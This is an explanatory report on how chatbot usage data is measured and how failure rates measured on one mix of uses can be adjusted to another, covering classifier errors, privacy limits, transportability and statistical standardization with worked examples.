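The table shows five measurements of how people use ChatGPT for health. The survey figure comes from *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), and the daily figure is an OpenAI estimate in Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026).

| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rutgers University | Conversations mainly about health | 10.2% |
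| Rutgers University | Conversations about health under a broader definition, including emotional support | 22% |
| Rutgers University | People with at least one conversation in which health was a main or secondary subject | 49% |
| *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* | Survey respondents who had used ChatGPT for health advice | 47.0% |
| Axios | People worldwide who ask ChatGPT about health each day | over 40 million |

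The first three rows describe the same panel. Emotional support makes up 20% of the conversations in the second row, or about 4.4% of all conversations. Without it, the health share would still be 17.6%, so most of the gap between the first two rows probably comes from conversations where health was not the main subject. Clio has a similar problem because it puts each conversation in only one group, although Anthropic estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

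Only the first two rows can be used with a failure rate per conversation. The share of people is more useful for estimating how many users could ever get bad medical advice. Converting the daily figure to a share requires the number of people who use ChatGPT each day.

The choice of product explains other gaps. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports from OpenAI's data that coding help made up 4.6% of consumer requests. Anthropic found that code and technical work made up about a sixth of what Claude produced in chat and Cowork, even without Claude Code, its separate coding product. Claude probably does attract more programmers, but the two companies also measured use differently. Anthropic classified whole conversations by what Claude produced, while OpenAI classified messages by what the user wanted.

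Inconsistent categories can also exaggerate the difference between two products' uses. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, puts work at 32.2% of consumer ChatGPT requests, which leaves about 68% for everything else. Personal use of Claude looks much lower, at 35% to 50%, but Anthropic counts coursework separately, while OpenAI presumably counts most of it as non-work.

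The estimates vary most for emotional conversations, in which some of the most serious failures occur. Chatterji and colleagues found that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages in 2025, while 4.4% of the Rutgers conversations were about emotional support. The Washington Post, as quoted by Slashdot, found that about 10% of chats involved emotions, role-play or social contact with the chatbot.

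The Post used a broader category and a different kind of source. *ChatGPT usage* quotes the newspaper's description of its sample, 47,000 English-language chats that users had shared publicly. People may be more likely to share an unusual chat than a request for a spreadsheet formula. A safety team that applied a fixed failure rate for emotional conversations to the 10% share would predict about five times as many failures as one that applied it to the 1.9% share.

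### Classifier errors and rare uses

Even a good classifier can badly overestimate how common a rare use is. Suppose 0.2% of conversations are with people in acute distress, as in the general assistant's mix A, and a classifier catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others.

Out of a million conversations, 2,000 involve acute distress, and the classifier flags 1,800 of them. It also wrongly flags 9,980 of the remaining 998,000. The measured share is therefore 11,780 in a million, or about 1.2%, which is about six times the true share of 0.2%. Only about 15% of the flagged conversations involve acute distress.

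The same errors hardly affect a common use. If the true share were 28%, the classifier would report 25.9%.

Researchers can correct the measured share if they know how often the classifier makes each kind of mistake. If *m* is the measured share and *p* the true one, then

m = 0.9p + 0.01(1 − p), so p = (m − 0.01)/0.89

This recovers the true share of 0.2%, but a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate causes a large error in the estimate. Assuming a rate of 1.1% gives a share of 0.09%, and assuming 0.9% gives 0.31%.

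To measure a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 38,000 ordinary conversations. According to a newsletter review, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues validated their classifiers on 149 WildChat conversations, and the human raters often disagreed. Even if a classifier raised no false alarms in 149 conversations, its actual rate could be as high as 2%. A check of that size is reasonable for broad topics such as writing but cannot support an estimate for acute distress.

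These errors also make estimated failure rates wrong. If the general assistant's owner used a distress share of 1.2% instead of 0.2%, the estimated average would rise from 22.8 to about 42 failures per 100,000 conversations.

The owner might also use the classifier to measure the failure rate in distress conversations. Since most flagged conversations are ordinary, the measured rate would be about 320 per 100,000 instead of the true 2,000. The two errors would nearly cancel in the overall average, but the owner would underestimate the risk to a person in distress by a factor of about six.

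The wording of a question can create false alarms too. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however minor. The company advises including an option such as "nothing notable".

### What usage data leaves out

Tamkin and colleagues left out Anthropic's business customers and everyone who uses Claude through its developer interface (API). Chatterji and colleagues studied only consumer ChatGPT accounts. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* notes that their study also excluded people under 18 and people who had not logged in. Neither study would show how often a hospital's software queries a model about drug doses, and the ChatGPT study would not show how often 15-year-olds ask about self-harm.

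Anthropic's June 2026 report includes API traffic that comes directly to the company, but it leaves out developers who reach Claude through another company's cloud service.

Some students in a small study, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), used temporary chats or deleted their histories to protect sensitive information. Those conversations would be missing from a donated history and may be missing from a company's sample.

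When people download a model and run it on their own computers, its developer gets no record of how they use it. Anyone planning to misuse a model has a good reason to run it this way, so data from hosted chatbots probably understates some kinds of misuse.

Even a complete record would cover only the conversations themselves. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio cannot establish what users intend or what they do after a conversation.

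### Privacy and rare uses

Clio discards small groups because a few people who share a rare disease and a job may be identifiable even without their names. The Imperial College researchers linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, though not to any person. Anthropic now plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially, which would make it harder to link a group to a particular tool or organization.

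Clio can miss rare uses, including many of those that matter most for safety. Tamkin and colleagues say that it is not useful for finding something like a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic also merges some groups that are too small to publish, so a rare use may be grouped with unrelated ones.

Suppose a use needed at least 500 conversations to appear as its own group. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, it would need a share of at least 0.2%, but in a sample of 10 million it would need only 0.005%. Processing the larger sample would cost only about $4,900 at Clio's 2024 rate. Larger samples would ease much of the conflict, but they would not reveal a dangerous use limited to one or two accounts.

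Companies could also publish the share of conversations of a given type without describing the conversations themselves. If OpenAI or Anthropic reported that 0.2% of conversations involved acute distress, readers would learn almost nothing about any individual. The company would still have to account for conversations that its classifier wrongly flagged.

Anthropic drops the minimum sizes when it uses Clio to look for violations of its rules. It can trace these results to individual accounts, and only a small number of authorized staff may see them. This lets the company look for rarer dangers, but users have to trust those staff with private information, and the public cannot tell what they found or missed.

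### Who outside the companies can check

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each team designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Claude answered the researchers' questions about each conversation, and the researchers received only the resulting groups and counts.

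The Stanford researchers found that more than half of the conversations involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo. Both properties affect how much harm a failure can do, but a list of topics would not show them.

The researchers were free to publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. But the company chose its partners, paid for the analysis and reviewed every group of conversations before sharing it. It edited or withheld groups that covered between 3.0% and 4.3% of conversations in each study, and says it did so only when they described how users had got around its safeguards.

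A more serious limit is that the outside researchers could not read the conversations to check whether Claude had misunderstood a question. They first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers, but some that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

Anyone can download OpenAI's totals and use them to check its calculations, but not its classification of messages. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, notes that the latest figures show a smaller rise in information seeking than OpenAI's earlier data did, but outsiders cannot reclassify the original messages to find out why.

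The Rutgers researchers have the conversations themselves, so they could check more directly by sorting their panel's messages into OpenAI's categories and comparing the results with OpenAI's US figures for the same months. A large difference would suggest a problem with one of the samples or classifiers. Close agreement would be good evidence about common uses such as writing, but not about rare ones, because both classifiers could raise similar false alarms.

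## When does a rate measured on one mix apply to another?

A failure rate measured on one mix of uses applies to another, after reweighting, if four conditions hold. Every kind of use in the new mix must also have occurred in the test, and each kind must fail equally often in both mixes. The system and the way of counting failures must also be the same. When some of these conditions don't hold, a weaker claim may still be true, such as that one model is safer than another.

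### The operational profile

In software engineering, Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, pointed out that any program of useful size accepts far more combinations of inputs than anyone could test. They proposed treating inputs as random draws from an operational profile, a list of the inputs a program receives in use and how often each occurs. If testers choose cases in the same proportions, the failure rate at the end of testing should match the rate in the field. A reliability figure therefore refers to a particular profile. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, also used the profile to decide which functions deserved the most development work.

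Testers sometimes depart from the profile on purpose, such as by leaving out repetitive cases to find failures faster. In Musa and Ackerman's example, this doubled the failure rate during testing. The engineers knew the factor, so they could halve the measured rate to predict the rate in operation. Converting OpenAI's scores on deliberately difficult conversations into a rate for ordinary ones would require its own conversion factor.

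Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, explain how to generate random test cases with the same probabilities as in real use. They warn that an error in those probabilities could in theory make a reliability estimate wrong by any amount. They thought there was too little experience to know in advance which approximations were safe, though some researchers expected the likely errors to do little harm. People use new software in ways its designers didn't foresee, and adding a feature can change how often they use the old ones. For products such as word processors, the reliability computed for an "average" user may not match what any actual user experiences.

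### Carrying test evidence to a new environment

A small change in the profile can undermine a safety claim if it affects a kind of use that has had few tests. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, studied this for nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when a measurement such as temperature leaves its safe range. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests across five classes of emergency without a failure. Only six of those tests come from the rarest class, which is expected to make up 0.2% of emergencies.

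If real emergencies follow the tested mix, engineers can be 95% confident that the system fails less than about once in 1,000. If the rare class makes up 10.2% of emergencies, they can claim only that the system fails less than about once in 25. The system has never failed, but six successful tests of the rare class are weak evidence about a tenth of its use. Another 300 successful tests of that class would have limited the increase in this upper bound to a little over twofold, instead of 40-fold.

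*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) found a similar effect inside a program. Suppose a program has two branches of equal length, and testers run one of them 99% of the time. If users then run both equally often, the worst-case failure rate rises 17-fold. If testers had run both equally often, the worst-case rate would have stayed the same even if users ran one branch 99% of the time. Testers who don't know the future mix therefore have a reason to spread tests evenly, although they need to reweight the resulting average before applying it to any real deployment.

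Sometimes an assessor has no separate rates for each kind of use, just a belief that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much such a belief is worth when new software replaces old. If the old system's failure probability is *p* and the assessor has confidence *c* that the new one is no worse, the expected failure probability of the new one could be as high as

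1 − c(1 − p)

With *p* at 1 in 10,000 and *c* at 95%, this comes to about 5%, or 500 times the old rate. Nearly all of that comes from the remaining 5% of doubt, where the worst case is that the new system always fails. Tests of the new system or further knowledge about it would lower the figure.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the same approach to a self-driving car that has worked through a winter and will now work through a summer in the same city. In its example, hazardous conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, which gives the assessor 90% confidence that summer is no worse, but 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving helps less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable.

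### The transport formula

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a general theory of transportability, the property that lets a result from one population validly apply to another. They draw a diagram of what causes what and mark each place where the two populations differ. As Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains, these diagrams establish when researchers can work out a causal effect in the target population from experiments elsewhere and observations of the target. Predicting a failure rate requires only a simple version, with two possible diagrams:

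- If only the mix differs, the diagram is: population → kind of use → failure.
- If the risk within a kind of use also differs, it has an additional arrow: population → failure.

In the simpler diagram, the population matters only because it changes how often each kind of use occurs. Someone who already knows the kind of use would learn nothing more about the chance of failure from knowing the population. The target failure rate R* is then

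R* = w₁\*r₁ + w₂\*r₂ + … = Σ wᵢ\*rᵢ

Here wᵢ\* is the share of target use in stratum *i*, and rᵢ is the failure rate measured in that stratum during the test. Applying the formula to the general assistant's rates and the companionship app's shares gives the app's average of 141 failures per 100,000 conversations.

The additional arrow means the target's failure rate differs from the measured one within at least some strata. The formula then generally gives the wrong answer, even if the company knows the shares exactly.

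### What has to match

Applying a measured rate to another mix requires **overlap**, meaning that every kind of use in the target deployment also occurs in the test. Waymo's record does not meet this condition for snowy mountain roads. Even where there is overlap, there may be too few tests to help, as with the six tests of the nuclear protection system.

**Equal rates within each stratum.** *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when the same record comes to represent different people. Its example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. When customers listened less, the researchers could estimate the model's new performance by giving more weight to past customers with low activity, with an average error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

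They then simulated a database fault that recorded zero activity for half the customers, many of whom were still listening. Reweighting treated them like past customers who really were inactive, and its error rose to 0.16. Assuming performance had not changed gave a smaller error, 0.09.

A stratum called "health questions" can cause the same problem. Suppose a company tests a chatbot with hospital staff and then offers it to the public. A clinician may type in a patient's age, symptoms and test results, while a patient may leave out the symptom that matters most. Bean and colleagues found a large gap between how chatbots performed on complete cases and how they performed in conversations with real people.

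Suppose the chatbot gives a harmful answer to 1% of clinicians' health questions and 5% of patients'. If clinicians ask 90% of the health questions in the test, the measured rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. If patients ask 90% of them after release, the rate is 4.6%. The company could know exactly what share of public use is health questions and still underestimate their failure rate by a factor of more than three.

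Separate strata for clinicians and patients would correct this if the patients in the test resemble those in the target. They may not, because a hospital patient can ask a nurse about a strange answer, while someone at home may have nobody to ask. The company could check by reviewing 500 health conversations from the public service. It should find about 7 failures if the rate is 1.4% and about 23 if it is 4.6%, a difference large enough to notice.

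**The same system, instructions and tools.** Strigini and Littlewood describe a strict approach in the nuclear industry, where assessors treat any changed program as a new one and restart their evaluation, because the change might introduce a fault whose effect nobody can bound. Chatbot developers change models and instructions too often for this to be practical, but they can repeat the tests most likely to give a different result. Even without an update, the tested system may not be the one people use, as in the election tests, which used Claude through a developer interface instead of the consumer app.

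**Failure must be defined and detected the same way in both mixes.** A language model that grades replies may be accurate for one chatbot and not for another. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) used replies from a single system to adjust a cheap grader's scores to match those of a more trusted one. They then checked the adjustment on a small sample of replies from each of four other systems. It still worked for three, but for a deliberately unhelpful chatbot the adjusted scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend repeating this check for each new system, period or group of users. If the check fails, they recommend adjusting the grader again or not reporting a score level.

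The trusted grader in the experiment was GPT-5, so the check measures whether two graders agree. It would miss a mistake that both make.

### Ranking, direction and level

Choosing between two models requires less information than predicting how often either will fail. If one model fails less often in every stratum, it has the lower average failure rate under any mix, assuming that the rates within strata carry over. If each model fails less often in some strata, which one has the lower average can depend on the mix. In the next table, model X has the same failure rates as the chatbot in the earlier example, and model Y is worse at writing and coding but better with people in acute distress.

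| Failures per 100,000 conversations | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and coding | 10 | 20 |
| Health and law | 100 | 100 |
| Acute distress | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| **Average under mix A (general assistant)** | **22.8** | **29.8** |
| **Average under mix B (companionship app)** | **141** | **97** |

Models often keep their ranking when the data changes. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues compared many image classifiers on familiar images and on images from changed conditions, such as wildlife photographs from new camera locations. The classifiers usually did worse on the new images, but those with higher accuracy in one setting tended to have higher accuracy in the other. Plotted against each other on a suitable scale, the two accuracies lay close to a straight line. Images of tissue from a different hospital were one exception, and later researchers found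 data on which models that did better in one setting did worse in the other.

Results for chatbots are also mixed. A ranking on voting questions carried over from English to Spanish, but one on medical cases may not have carried over to conversations with real people. A biased grader can reverse a ranking. Landesberg and Narayan warn that language models, when used as graders, often give higher scores to long replies regardless of quality, so the wordier of two chatbots may score higher but satisfy users less.

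A claim about the direction of change is stronger, because it compares two dates as well as two versions of a model. Suppose an update halves the failure rate in every stratum, so the average under mix A falls from 22.8 to 11.4. If users meanwhile shift from mix A to mix B, the service's actual failure rate rises from 22.8 to 70.5. A test on mix A would then show an improvement even though the service fails more often than before.

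The level of the failure rate is the hardest to carry over. If a grader misses half the failures of both models, their ranking is still correct, but both measured failure rates are half the true rates. The direction of change is also still correct if the grader makes the same error at both dates. A company choosing between two models may need only the ranking, but one that promises fewer than 50 failures per 100,000 conversations needs all four conditions to hold, at least approximately. A straight line like the one for image classifiers can help predict the level only if someone has already tested other models in both settings.

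### When sound results fail to combine

A claim about real use often relies on several studies. A developer might show that a model answers legal questions well, and a law firm might show that its lawyers catch most errors in AI drafts. Reynolds argues that each result can be sound even if the conclusion people draw from combining them is not. He discusses this problem as one of "projectibility", a term he takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman and uses to mean whether the evidence justifies extending a result from observed cases to particular unobserved ones.

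Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a research tool's drafts. Suppose also that the tool fails to find a controlling court decision on 20% of requests. The test does not measure searching, and the lawyers check only the citations in the draft, so the omission goes undetected. A fifth of the finished memos are therefore defective, even though both measured rates are correct.

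Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved text from trusted databases. Reynolds cites Magesh and colleagues (2025), who tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that both companies' tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

The results of two studies can also be impossible to combine, even when both examine the same drafts. Reynolds imagines that a system with a high benchmark score mostly omits important cases, while one with a low score mostly invents citations, which are easier to spot than omissions. Suppose each system writes 1,000 drafts and reviewers check them all for defects.

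| | High-scoring system | Low-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 100 | 400 |
| Defects that reviewers catch | 55 | 395 |
| Defects left after review | 45 | 5 |
| Defects left if reviewers caught 90% from each system | 10 | 40 |

Reviewers catch 450 of the 500 defects, or 90%. If a law firm applied that average to each system, it would choose the high-scoring one, which leaves nine times as many defects as the other. The firm needs a separate catch rate for each system, and it cannot calculate them from a report that gives only the average.

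To prevent such mistakes, Reynolds recommends checking that the result of one study and the starting point of the next refer to the same system, cases, operating conditions, outcome and period. Analysts must then ask whether anything they averaged over, such as the type of defect, changes the result of the next step. They must also carry forward the uncertainty in each estimate, including any that the studies share because they used related models or the same test questions.

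A firm can avoid much of this by testing its finished workflow on its own requests. In Reynolds's invented example, a firm tests 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice periods, and will accept defects in at most 3% of reviewed memos. It finds 1 defective memo in the first group and 18 in the second. With 95% confidence, the first rate is below 2.35% and the second above 5.9%. The firm has good evidence for using the tool on termination clauses but not on notice periods, although both are "employment law". It no longer needs the benchmark for this decision, but would have to test again after a major change to the tool.

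### Bounds for untested uses

When overlap fails, a company can still calculate the lowest and highest failure rates that its evidence allows. Suppose it knows the rate *r* for most of the target use but has no data on a share *q*. The untested uses might never fail or always fail, so the average must lie between

(1 − q)r and (1 − q)r + q

The range is exactly *q* wide. If the general assistant's rate of 22.8 per 100,000 applies to 99% of the target use and nothing is known about the other 1%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 22.6 to 1,022.6 per 100,000. An uncertainty of one percentage point hardly matters for a common failure, such as a dull reply, but it can make the average almost uninformative for a rare and serious one.

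Assuming that the untested uses fail no more often than conversations with people in acute distress would lower the upper limit of the range to 42.6. But that assumption needs justification, and it is weakest for uses that nobody has thought of.

If the company tests 300 random conversations from the missing 1% and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate there is below about 1%. Treating the rate for the tested 99% as exact, the upper limit for the whole service would then be about 32.6 failures per 100,000 conversations. Testing these 300 conversations would reduce the uncertainty far more than testing another million from the uses already covered.

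Reweighting can also give an upper bound when failure rates within strata differ between the test and the target. If no stratum fails more than twice as often in the target as in the test, the target's average cannot be more than twice the reweighted estimate. For the companionship app, that limit is 282 per 100,000. A factor of two would cover the average difference between English and Spanish answers about voting, but not the 13-fold difference between giving the system complete medical cases and having real people describe them.

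Some evidence about a new setting can come only from using the system there. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues for releasing self-driving cars in stages. Early stages limit the risk while evidence is limited, and safe operation in one stage supports stronger predictions for the next. A chatbot company could similarly offer a new service to a few thousand users and review their conversations before expanding it. This would work better for failures that reviewers can see in a conversation than for harms that appear months later.

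## How is a rate adjusted to a different mix?

To adjust a failure rate to a different mix, an analyst measures the rate for each kind of use and averages those rates, weighting each by that use's share of the new mix. If a kind of use is rare in the test but common in the target deployment, the adjusted rate can depend on a handful of failures. Hospital statisticians have adjusted death rates in similar ways for decades, and some have found that the adjustment can make a comparison less fair.

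### A better model with a worse average

Suppose a company's customers use model P mostly for long coding tasks and model Q mostly for short ones.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 2 failures in 200 (1%) | 16 failures in 800 (2%) |
| Long tasks | 80 failures in 800 (10%) | 30 failures in 200 (15%) |
| **All tasks, as used** | **82 in 1,000 (8.2%)** | **46 in 1,000 (4.6%)** |
| **Half short, half long** | **5.5%** | **8.5%** |

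Model P fails less often than Model Q at both kinds of task, but its overall failure rate is nearly twice as high because people give it harder work. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A buyer who compared only the overall rates would choose Q and get more failures on any mix of short and long tasks. Real usage data could easily contain such a reversal, since Anthropic found that people picked its most capable models more often for software development than for tutoring.

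The bottom row gives both models the same mix, which removes the effect of who uses which. This is direct standardization.

### Direct standardization

Suppose the owner of the general assistant reviews 100,000 conversations from mix A and wants to know how often the same model would fail in the companionship app, which has mix B. The failure counts in the table are the averages expected from a review of this size, so one is not a whole number.

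| Stratum | Conversations tested | Failures | Failures per 100,000 | Share in mix B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and coding | 90,000 | 9 | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Health and law | 9,800 | 9.8 | 100 | 35% | 35 |
| Acute distress | 200 | 4 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| All conversations | 100,000 | 22.8 | 22.8 | 100% | **141** |

The last column adds up to the standardized rate, R\* = Σ wᵢ\*rᵢ. The result is correct if the stratum rates are correct, but 100 of the 141 failures come from a stratum with only 200 tested conversations.

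Four failures in the 200 distress conversations is a rate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.55% to 5.0%. The other two strata contribute 41 failures per 100,000. The distress stratum adds about 27 at the low end of its interval and about 252 at the high end, so the total is between 68 and 293. Uncertainty in this one stratum makes the high estimate more than four times the low one, even though the test included 100,000 conversations.

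The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, covers all the strata at once. If nᵢ is the number of conversations tested in stratum *i*, then

SE² = Σ (wᵢ\*)² rᵢ(1 − rᵢ)/nᵢ

This gives a standard error of about 51 per 100,000. The distress stratum accounts for 95% of SE².

A stratum with no cases causes a different problem. Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013), in *Direct risk standardisation*, imagine a hospital with 20 deaths per 100 admissions among children, 10 among adults and 20 among elderly patients. A second hospital admits no children, and its death rates for adults and elderly patients are 20% higher. If patients nationally are 25% children, 50% adults and 25% elderly, the standardized rates are 15 deaths per 100 admissions for the first hospital and 12 for the second. The second hospital's standardized rate is 20% lower, despite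 its higher death rates in both groups it admits, because the calculation gives it a death rate of zero for children.

Rescaling the remaining shares to total 100% raises the second hospital's rate to 16. It now looks worse, but by only 7%. An analyst with no test conversations from people in distress could make the same mistake by leaving out that stratum, which would give the companionship app a rate of 41 instead of 141.

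### Weighting each conversation

Another way to do the same calculation is to give each tested conversation a weight, equal to its stratum's share in the target divided by its share in the test:

vᵢ = wᵢ\*/wᵢ

The weights are 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 for writing and coding, 0.35/0.098 = 3.57 for health and law, and 0.05/0.002 = 25 for acute distress. Dividing the total weight of the failed conversations by the total weight of all conversations again gives 141 per 100,000. This version also works when weights vary smoothly, for example with conversation length.

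It also makes the weakness of the estimate easier to see. One more failure among the people in distress would raise the adjusted rate by 25 per 100,000, which is more than the unadjusted average.

Analysts often summarize the cost of unequal weights with an effective sample size:

ESS = (Σv)²/Σv²

Over all conversations, the weights add up to 100,000 and their squares add up to about 290,000 (40,000 for writing and coding, 125,000 for health and law, and 125,000 for distress). The effective sample size is therefore 100,000²/290,000, or about 34,500, which suggests that the test is as informative as 34,500 random conversations from mix B.

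The effective sample size of 34,500 is far too high. A random sample of that many conversations from mix B would have a standard error of about 20 per 100,000. The weighted estimate's actual standard error is 51 per 100,000, which is what a random sample of about 5,500 would give. The formula uses only the weights, which treats outcomes as equally variable in every stratum, but they vary most among people in distress, who also have the largest weights.

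Landesberg and Narayan found a more extreme failure when they reweighted replies instead of requests. They weighted each of one chatbot's replies by how much more likely another chatbot was to write it. At first, the effective sample size was less than 1% of the actual number of replies. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but the method still ranked only 47% of chatbot pairs correctly, about the rate expected by chance. The first chatbot had written too few replies of the kind the others would write. When the researchers had each chatbot write new replies and scored those with an adjusted grader, they ranked 94% of pairs correctly.

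They also derived a lower limit on the standard error of any reweighted estimate. Suppose a kind of use has share α in the target and β in a test of *n* cases, and outcomes within it have standard deviation σ. Then the standard error is at least

σα/√(βn)

For the distress stratum, σ is √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14, so the limit is 0.14 × 0.05/√200, or about 49.5 per 100,000. That is nearly all of the actual standard error of 51. Unlike the effective sample size, this formula identifies the stratum that needs more tests.

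### Choosing what to test

If a developer knows the target mix before the test, it can choose how many conversations to review in each stratum. The smallest standard error comes from making each stratum's number of tests proportional to its target share times its standard deviation, a rule known as Neyman allocation:

| Stratum | Share in mix B | Standard deviation | Product | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
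| Writing and coding | 0.60 | 0.010 | 0.0060 | 25% |
| Health and law | 0.35 | 0.032 | 0.0111 | 46% |
| Acute distress | 0.05 | 0.140 | 0.0070 | 29% |

The standard error is then the sum of the products divided by the square root of the number of tests, which is 0.0241/√100,000, or about 8 per 100,000. It was 51 per 100,000 before, with the same number of conversations.

The rule uses the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure, but a rough guess at them is good enough here. Dividing the 100,000 tests equally among the three strata also gives a standard error of about 8, while testing in the proportions of mix B gives about 12. A small pilot would be enough to avoid a bad plan.

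Finding enough conversations with people in distress may be harder than choosing how many to test. The best plan needs about 29,000 of them. They make up 0.2% of the general assistant's traffic, so a classifier would have to pick them out of about 14.5 million conversations without too many false alarms. An easier plan is to keep the original test and add 2,000 distress conversations, which reduces the standard error to about 19. Enlarging the test in the proportions of mix A would take about 630,000 more conversations to achieve the same improvement.

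Running the same prompt repeatedly is a poor substitute for finding new ones. Milletarì and Kundu show that if a test has *M* tasks with *N* attempts at each, the squared standard error of the average is

(τ² + s²/N)/M

Here τ² is the variance of the true failure rate from task to task, and s² is the average variance between attempts at the same task. More attempts per task shrink only the s² term. Suppose a model fails half the time on one distress prompt in 25 and never on the others, so its average failure rate is 2%. Trying 200 different prompts once each gives a standard error of 1.0 percentage points. Trying 20 prompts ten times each also produces 200 replies to review, but the standard error is 2.3 points.

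### Borrowing from similar strata

Dividing use into finer strata leaves fewer cases in each. Suppose the 200 distress conversations cover five topics, with 40 conversations on each, and the failures number 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2. The measured rates are 0%, 0%, 2.5%, 2.5% and 5%. Forty conversations are too few to conclude that the model never fails on a topic.

Partial pooling moves each rate toward the average of similar strata, and moves it further when the stratum is small. A simple version adds *k* imaginary conversations at the average rate *m*:

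adjusted rate = (Fᵢ + km)/(nᵢ + k)

With *k* = 100 and *m* = 2%, the five rates become 1.4%, 1.4%, 2.1%, 2.1% and 2.9%. The analyst should choose a larger *k* if the topics appear to have similar failure rates and a smaller one if the rates appear to differ a lot. Statistical software can usually estimate *k* from the data when there are enough strata.

Pooling reduces random error but can introduce bias. If the fifth topic's true failure rate is 5%, the pooled figure is much too low. The choice of group matters even more. Pulling the whole distress stratum toward the general assistant's average of 22.8 per 100,000, again with *k* = 100, would lower its estimated rate from 2% to 1.3% and the companionship app's estimate from 141 to 108. Nothing suggests that distressed people's conversations fail about as often as requests for spreadsheet formulas, so the estimates would only look more precise.

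A regression extends this idea to several characteristics at once. It might estimate the separate effects of topic, language and conversation length on failure, pulling poorly measured effects toward zero. The analyst then predicts the failure probability of each conversation in the target and averages the predictions. If the test had no Spanish conversations about self-harm, the regression can still give a prediction for them by combining the effect of Spanish with the effect of self-harm. That prediction will be too low if the two together are worse than their separate effects imply.

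Cheap automatic scores can help when expert review is the bottleneck. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, have experts check a random sample of answers in a stratum and a cheap grader score them all. The estimate is

Ȳ − β(S̄ₗ − S̄)

Here Ȳ is the experts' average score on the answers they checked, S̄ₗ is the cheap grader's average on those same answers, and S̄ is its average on all answers in the stratum. The coefficient β depends on how strongly the two kinds of score are correlated. If the cheap grader scored the checked answers higher than the rest, they were probably better than typical, so the formula lowers the estimate. If it scores every answer too high by the same amount, the error cancels in the subtraction.

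On eight benchmarks, this method made estimates 2.7 to 11 times as efficient, so it could save a lot of expert time. But those benchmarks measure ordinary right and wrong answers. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations, it would help only if the cheap grader could pick out many of the failures.

### Observed over expected failures

Direct standardization needs a failure rate for every stratum. Indirect standardization needs only a deployment's total failures and its mix, along with stratum rates from some reference. It compares the failures that happened with the number to expect at the reference rates:

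ratio = 100 × observed failures/Σ nᵢrᵢ

The companionship company in an earlier example had half the general assistant's failure rate in every stratum but three times its average rate. Over 200,000 of the company's conversations, the general assistant's stratum rates would give 282 failures. The company observes 141, so its ratio is 50, which correctly shows that its model fails half as often on equivalent use. The company does not need to know which strata the 141 failures came from to calculate this ratio.

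A ratio of 50 would be easy to misuse because each ratio compares a deployment with the reference, not with another deployment. Take model Y from the previous section, which is worse than the reference model at writing and coding but better with people in distress. Under mix A it has 29.8 failures per 100,000, against 22.8 predicted from the reference, a ratio of 131. Under mix B it has 97, against a predicted 141, a ratio of 69. A product with mix A would appear to have a poor model and a product with mix B a good one, although both use model Y.

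*Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) makes the same point with two imaginary hospitals. At both, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of other patients die, compared with 6% and 2% nationally. The hospital where 20% of patients are urgent has a standardized mortality ratio of 136, and the one where 80% are urgent has a ratio of 61.5. The ratios would be equal if the hospitals' death rates for urgent and other patients differed from the national rates by the same factor.

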